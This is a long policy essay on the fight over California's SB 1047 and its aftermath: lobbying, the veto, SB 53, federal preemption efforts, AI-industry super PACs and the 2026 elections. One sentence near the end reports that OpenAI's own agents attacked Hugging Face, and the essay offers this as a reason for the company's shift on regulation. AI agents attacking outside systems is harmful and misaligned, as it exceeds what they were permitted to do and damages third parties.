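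Ball may be right about some of the signers, since signing a letter does not show that someone has thought hard about its contents. But at least one, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, had a longer history with the subject. Alexander describes him as a long-time effective altruist, and he is married to Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove Sam Altman when she was on OpenAI's board.

Other groups supported the bill because of earlier failures to regulate. ParentsTogether Action (2024) told Newsom that parents were "always playing catch up" with threats such as social media and gun violence. This argument for acting before harm occurs doesn't depend on any particular forecast about AI. The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* mentions that feminist groups also wrote to Newsom. The co-sponsors' motives had been just as mixed.

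In their joint release on the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also listed as supporters service, food and iron workers' unions, the state labour federation, more than 100 youth leaders and several startups. They said over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition. Even if every caller lived in California, the callers made up only about one in 10,000 residents. Most of the organisations in the coalition also worked on many other causes.

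Newsom could satisfy some of the coalition's members without signing SB 1047. About a week before the artists published their letter, he signed two bills that restrict the use of digital copies of performers, and SAG-AFTRA pictured him signing them beside its president, Fran Drescher. The union had therefore won protections its members directly needed before he decided on SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported in its story on the veto that he drew attention to 17 AI bills he had signed in recent weeks.

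### The opponents' access to Newsom

The legislature had not overridden a governor's veto for more than four decades, so Newsom's decision was effectively final.

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times in September that his decision on SB 1047 might depend on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. If he meant this, access to him mattered more than the number of endorsements, and opponents had paid for some of that access. Lovely cites a Fast Company report that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto. Kinney hosted the 2020 birthday dinner at which Newsom broke the state's Covid rules. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom for its first formal lobbying in the state.

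Opponents also put public pressure on Newsom. Zoe Lofgren organised a letter from eight Democratic members of Congress urging him to veto the bill, and Pelosi issued a statement against it the next day. Lovely could find no earlier case in which Pelosi had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill. He also calculated that Lofgren and two other signers from Silicon Valley, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies and investors. That total includes donations from the companies' employees, some of whom live in these members' districts, so it is weak evidence that donations led the members to sign.

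Alexander offered a fuller explanation for the veto, based partly on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. He wrote that the investor Ron Conway had "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and guessed that Newsom owed him favours. Conway had helped to organise technology companies against the 2021 attempt to remove Newsom from office, and had given $200,000 to oppose it. The donation is on record, but the claim about lobbying is second-hand. The actor Mark Ruffalo, who signed the artists' letter, had also backed Newsom in 2021, so the governor had old allies on both sides.

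Alexander also repeated a rumour from insiders that Pelosi was trying to hold Wiener back because he might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. He presented this as a conspiratorial possibility, and nothing in the public record of the SB 1047 fight confirms it.

It is unclear from these contacts what changed Newsom's mind, or whether he already opposed the bill. In mid-September he said publicly that he worried it might have a "chilling effect" on the industry, and that day bettors on the prediction market Polymarket cut its chance of becoming law from 46 to 20 percent. He could have had this concern even if he owed no one a favour. The artists published their letter a week later, when he may have largely made up his mind.

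The best evidence that supporters lacked access to the governor is Wiener's statement, in the co-sponsors' joint release, that he would have welcomed the veto message's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. He had spent months negotiating with companies and committees, apparently without learning what the governor would sign.

### Whether the concessions won anyone over

Wiener's August amendments addressed many specific complaints, which gave critics of those provisions a reason to reconsider. The table lists some who took a public position.

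| Critic | Position after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moved from "support if amended" to saying that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Samuel Hammond, a fellow at a centrist think tank | Dropped his opposition and called the bill very reasonable |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | Said the changes further addressed his two main concerns |
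| Dean Ball | Still opposed |
| Zoe Lofgren | Still opposed |
| AI Alliance | Still opposed |
| Chamber of Progress and R Street | Still opposed |

Those who changed position were mostly individuals with specific objections, and Anthropic was the only large AI developer to do so. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition six days after Wiener announced the changes. On 28 August a group of technology and business organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which still called it "heavy-handed". When the AI Alliance commented on a possible veto, it said its concerns from May remained.

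Musk and the artists also came out for the bill after the amendments, but they had not been among its opponents. Most of the public already supported the bill, too. AIPI found 65 percent support in early August and, as Lovely reported, 70 percent later that month, a difference within the polls' margins of error. The jointly worded poll then found 62 percent support for the weaker bill.

The concessions largely failed to split the industry, if Wiener hoped they would. Most opponents objected to more than the provisions he changed, and some, such as Meta, would still have faced liability for models they released openly. But the concessions might have kept some wavering legislators from voting no.

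### A broad front or smaller bills

After the veto, supporters argued about whom to work with next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a much larger bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation and rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics groups, which focus on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

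Ball replied the day after the veto, in the same essay that criticised the actors. He admitted that such an alliance could work, given how the public felt about AI. But he thought AI safety supporters were unusually friendly to science and technology, and would lose this by joining a general movement against AI. He also feared what the allies would ask for. California already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI, and Ball expected a broad alliance to demand similar paperwork from everyone else. Instead, he proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller measures that both sides could support.

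Alexander answered that SB 1047 was already the compromise. He had once assumed that the left would never accept an alliance, but two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, had covered the bill sympathetically. He acknowledged that the Jacobin article was by Lovely, an effective altruist. Alexander thought the fight had shown left-wing critics that AI safety supporters would stand up to technology companies. He did not want to become a socialist, but he was willing to compare Ball's offer with the left's and take the better one.

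Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, took a position between these two. Like Ball, they advised supporters to write a more carefully tailored bill. They blamed part of the opposition on unfamiliar legal language and arguably unnecessary provisions, such as penalties for perjury. But they also wanted a mandatory minimum of "transparency and diligence", and thought independent audits could help standards develop. They urged legislators to keep the bill's "trust but verify" approach.

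The passage of SB 53 mostly vindicated Ball's advice. Kohler and Klaus were right that a tailored bill could succeed, but the one that did left out the audits and the duty of care. (Their phrase "trust but verify" also turned up in the approach of Newsom's expert group. That is not quite independent confirmation, since the president of the Carnegie Endowment, where they worked, was one of its leaders.)

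Alexander was closer to right in doubting that a slightly weaker bill would win over any opponents. Even after far larger cuts, the main business lobbies did not support SB 53, and OpenAI did so only after it became law. Anthropic supported SB 53, but it had already come close to supporting SB 1047. The compromise worked because Newsom accepted it, and he had more reason to accept it because Wiener based the bill on the findings of experts Newsom had chosen. A stronger bill with the same backing might also have passed, though the late removal of audits suggests its chances were poor.

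Nobody really tested Wiblin's idea. Wiener kept part of the old coalition for SB 53, but he did not add the other groups' demands to the bill. SAG-AFTRA had supported the same bill as the AI safety groups in 2024, but the next year it pursued its own priorities and sponsored a different bill, AB 412. KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento* describes AB 412 as a bill to help copyright holders find out whether AI developers had used their work.

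## Whether the fight provoked an organized backlash

While the coalition behind SB 1047 was drifting apart, some of the bill's opponents were raising money. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had campaigned hardest against the bill, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started with more than $100 million for the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. If SB 1047 created this opposition, the bill did serious harm to AI safety supporters without ever becoming law.

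### Opposition before February 2024

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was already resisting AI regulation when Wiener introduced SB 1047. Lovely's *Lies and deception* describes an open letter the firm sent to President Biden in November 2023, claiming that the "black box" nature of AI models had been "resolved". Researchers still can't fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and a specialist at Google DeepMind called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, later retracted the claim.

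The startup investor Y Combinator seems to have been slower to object. In an open letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had consulted in 2023, that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions, and that a16z had joined the discussion later in the legislative process. When the Senate passed the bill in May, neither firm had yet mounted a public campaign against it that troubled legislators.

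### What the 2024 campaign added

That changed in June, when Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) covered the letter on the 24th, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed it. At about the same time, a16z published its own open letter. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a16z also set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives and a warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Wiener told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

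Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false, though it was based on a real clause requiring developers to sign certain statements under penalty of perjury. Brookings explained that a person commits perjury in California only by stating something they know to be untrue. For example, a prosecutor could in principle have charged a chief technology officer who certified that the company had tested its model for help with cyberattacks while knowing that it had not. An officer whose company ran the tests but missed a danger would have made an honest mistake. Brookings added that such charges are rare, though some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company.

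On 2 August, a16z defended a more careful version of the claim in a letter to Wiener, which Pirate Wires (2024) reported was 14 pages long and sent by the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements, such as how much harm a model might cause. It said their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative. The point about long lists is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim about jail, because an officer who leaves out a risk they honestly consider negligible has not lied.

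The letter contained plainer mistakes. In it, a16z argued that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that some had *raised* that much from investors to pay for it. It also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded a threshold of 3×10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, but a16z had counted the computing power used to train each of the three from scratch. The bill would not have covered them, because none had reached 10^26 operations.

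Wiener also made a mistake in his July letter to the two firms. He assured them that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties *and* a catastrophe followed, but the bill at the time let the state seek fines before any harm occurred. Three weeks later, Anthropic asked him to cut back that power.

Brookings found that opponents had misrepresented SB 1047 on four subjects: how certain developers had to be that a model was safe, what perjury meant, how far the shutdown rule reached, and which developers the bill covered. It was less sure about the shutdown rule because the June wording was inconsistent. It also thought the false claims had influenced the amendments, including the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". If so, the campaign won concessions by criticizing provisions that were not in the bill. But Anthropic had separately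 asked for some of the same changes, such as removing the reference to perjury, so the false claims do not fully explain the amendments.

Lovely describes how such claims moved from a16z to people with more standing. Fei-Fei Li, whose company a16z had invested in, repeated the "kill switch" warning in Fortune. Nancy Pelosi cited Li and the eight members of Congress who opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members. These citations show that the opponents had learned to support each other in public, but not that each of them got their opinion from a16z. Zoe Lofgren, for example, had her own detailed objections.

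The August amendments to SB 1047 did little to calm the argument. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* said the amended bill no longer jailed researchers for publishing open models and "only fines them enough to bankrupt" any individual or small company. The article blamed the bill on "Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of one of its co-sponsors. For opponents like this, the fight was about the AI safety movement as well as the bill.

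### The push for federal preemption

In December 2024, after the veto, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead in the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). The following year the argument moved to Washington, where Republicans tried to pass a federal law overriding state rules on AI.

The first attempts at federal preemption of state AI laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal, and an attempt to put one in a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026, House Republican leaders and the White House considered attaching preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* called this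 their third try.

President Trump had meanwhile tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. A new task force in the Department of Justice would then consider challenging them in court. The order also directed Commerce to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with such laws. The task force started in January, but Commerce had not finished its evaluation several months later, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

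The most serious attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. In exchange, it would have imposed national duties on the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes those duties, many of which closely follow SB 53. The draft covered companies above the same revenue threshold as SB 53, required each to publish a "frontier AI framework", and defined a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage thresholds.

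In some ways the draft was much stricter than SB 53, which it would have displaced. It required independent audits every six months, while SB 53 requires none. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could have owed $30 million. Under SB 53, it could owe $1 million if a court counted that as one violation. But the draft's duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

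House Democrats objected to the draft within hours, and its drafters later split it into 11 bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to Trahan's office, the package would have replaced the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no part of the package had reached a full House vote by 17 September.

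### Leading the Future

Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, run Leading the Future. Both had senior roles at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods they copied. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, the early backers included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. Meta was starting a separate committee in California and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who opposed AI regulation.

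Fairshake had shown how a single industry could use elections to discourage regulation. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had been critical of cryptocurrency, and he lost. Other politicians who saw this might decide not to oppose the industry, even if Fairshake spent nothing in their own races.

Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave it another $25 million the following spring, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported. The network supported Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another, and paid for issue ads through a nonprofit that can keep its donors private. The Republicans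 it backed included Obernolte, whom it called a proven "legislative champion" on AI.

### The subpoenas and Sacks's charge

In October 2025, two disputes convinced many safety groups that they had become targets. Nathan Calvin, who had helped promote SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of Encode, revealed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plans to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised it.

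As Zeff reported, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Those are fair questions for a group that joins a lawsuit. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a bill with little obvious connection to the restructuring. Like the Gray Swan charge the year before, the subpoenas shifted attention from safety groups' proposals to their possible backers.

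The same month, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a month earlier. That law is a poor example of a rule designed to harm startups, because it exempts small companies from most of its duties.

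Leading the Future launched two months before these disputes, so neither can explain it. But they suggest what had angered the industry's allies by then. Sacks complained about state laws in general and Anthropic in particular, and OpenAI said its concern was Musk.

### Money for the other side

Supporters of regulation built their own network around Public First, co-founded by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of the $80 million the group had raised came from Anthropic, which would be $40 million, but Axios reported that Anthropic had given nothing after its first donation. Outsiders can't easily tell which report is right.

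Leading the Future greatly helped its rivals raise money. In November 2025 it entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district to stop Alex Bores, the state legislator who had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for advanced AI. Committees that favoured AI safety then spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Most of that money came from Public First's network. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million came from a group backed partly by AI workers. Employees of AI companies also gave over $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

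Another committee, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, who both lost. The committee promised to keep opposing candidates backed by the AI industry, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### What happened in the 2026 elections

Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with about 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39. This looked like a success for Fairshake's method, since Leading the Future had spent over $8 million against Bores, but Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, along with at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's odds on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. The attacks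 may have helped him by making him famous.

Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". OpenAI's employees then protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Defeating Bores therefore seems to have cost the network that donation, which was about three times what it spent on the race. Conway distanced himself from the group in October.

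Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in San Francisco in November, although she had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported that he had 55 percent to Chan's 44 with a little over half the votes counted. Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him. Chan was a progressive with union backing, and housing, health care and Wiener's long record in San Francisco also mattered in the race. His victory was therefore hardly a referendum on SB 1047, though it does show that writing the bill did not ruin his career.

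The table compares the two largest networks, using figures from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | A light national framework | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Spending on Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

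Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed may not support its positions either. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became Florida's governor-elect, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. In South Carolina, groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

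A national Democratic wave makes it hard to say what any of this money achieved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Both AI networks had largely stopped spending on contested races by the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a count by The Intercept that the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so a candidate might not have wanted the industry's help.

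### Did SB 1047 cause the mobilisation?

The order of events offers some evidence that the fight provoked an organized backlash. In early 2024 few investors were campaigning against state AI laws. By August investors had a website, form letters, lobbyists and allies in Congress, and a year later a16z was paying for a national network.

But Leading the Future's founders gave a broader reason. At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto said they would be the "counterforce" to people who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). SB 1047 was not part of that patchwork, because Newsom had vetoed it. Moffatt later told Fox News that the network backed candidates who understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". The launch came almost 11 months after the veto but less than two months after the Senate rejected preemption, which the industry wanted, by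 99 to 1. The Senate vote therefore seems the more likely trigger.

Leading the Future's choice of targets also counts against SB 1047 as the main cause. If its donors had wanted revenge for the bill, or to warn anyone who might copy it, the obvious target was Wiener, who wrote it. Even if the network thought Wiener was too popular to beat, as it may have, it chose to oppose Bores, who had written a law that was already enacted. When Bores lost in late June, he was still the only candidate the network had opposed, and Wiener had already got through his own primary.

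A more modest claim is that SB 1047 gave existing opponents practice and contacts. Of the five early backers named above, a16z had fought the bill publicly, Conway had apparently lobbied against it, and Brockman's company had asked Wiener to leave the matter to Congress. Some arguments also reappeared. In August 2024, a16z told Wiener that his bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, and in December 2025 Trump ordered officials to look for state laws that did the same. But lawyers have long used that argument against state regulation, so the White House could have arrived at it without a16z's letter.

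Leading the Future probably learned more from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, than from the fight over SB 1047. Opponents of the bill relied on letters, lobbyists and a governor's veto in 2024, whereas Leading the Future used advertising to influence elections. It took that method and both its leaders from the cryptocurrency industry. The SB 1047 fight may have added a group of AI investors and executives who already knew they agreed.

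The money at stake and national politics might also have produced a similar campaign without the fight over SB 1047. By 2025, states were passing laws on deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and workplace surveillance. Trahan's office said her draft with Obernolte would at least partly override two California laws, one on disclosing training data and one on watermarks. Neither law is about catastrophic risks. Technology companies would have had a reason to seek preemption even if no state had tried to regulate those risks.

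A rough calculation shows why the campaign could be worth its cost to the companies and their investors. If strict state laws would take an assumed 1 percent, or about $8.5 billion, off OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a $125 million campaign would pay for itself by making those laws 1.5 percentage points less likely, counting only the benefit to OpenAI. Other companies could benefit too, and a16z had told Wiener in 2024 that it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

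Political giving in 2026 also didn't follow the old division over SB 1047. Musk had endorsed the bill, yet he spent more than $445 million on the midterms, far more than either AI network, including about $224 million to help Republicans in Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Most of these donors had far more at stake in taxes, cryptocurrency, government contracts or the president's goodwill than in one Californian bill.

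Money and national politics therefore explain most of the mobilisation, including its size. SB 1047 probably made it happen somewhat sooner and helped determine who joined. Greater certainty would require the donors' private messages from the first half of 2025, because large political donors rarely explain publicly what first angered them. There is much better evidence that the mobilisation in turn provoked AI safety supporters. NDTV Profit reports that Bores's defeat mobilised them, and Brockman's employees left little doubt about what had upset them.

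### Rules that advanced despite the opposition

In August 2024, Anthropic warned that badly designed rules could turn people against regulating catastrophic risk. Part of the industry later organised against regulation, but that did not stop politicians from proposing it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a month after Leading the Future launched, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December while the group was attacking the bill's author. Illinois followed with a law on the most advanced models, and legislators there and in California took up outside checks again.

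In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, even Trump administration officials considered requiring government clearance before companies released some advanced models, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. The National Law Review reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of new drugs.

OpenAI went further than it had in 2024 when, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September 2026. Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which is a more obvious reason for the change than anything safety groups did. The change was not a complete reversal, since OpenAI had always said it preferred federal rules, and a weak national law could still replace stronger state ones.

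The elections made that outcome less likely. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also add rules on AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

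Stopping a bill is still much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the elections that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". With 56 seats, the Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans, and then Trump's signature.
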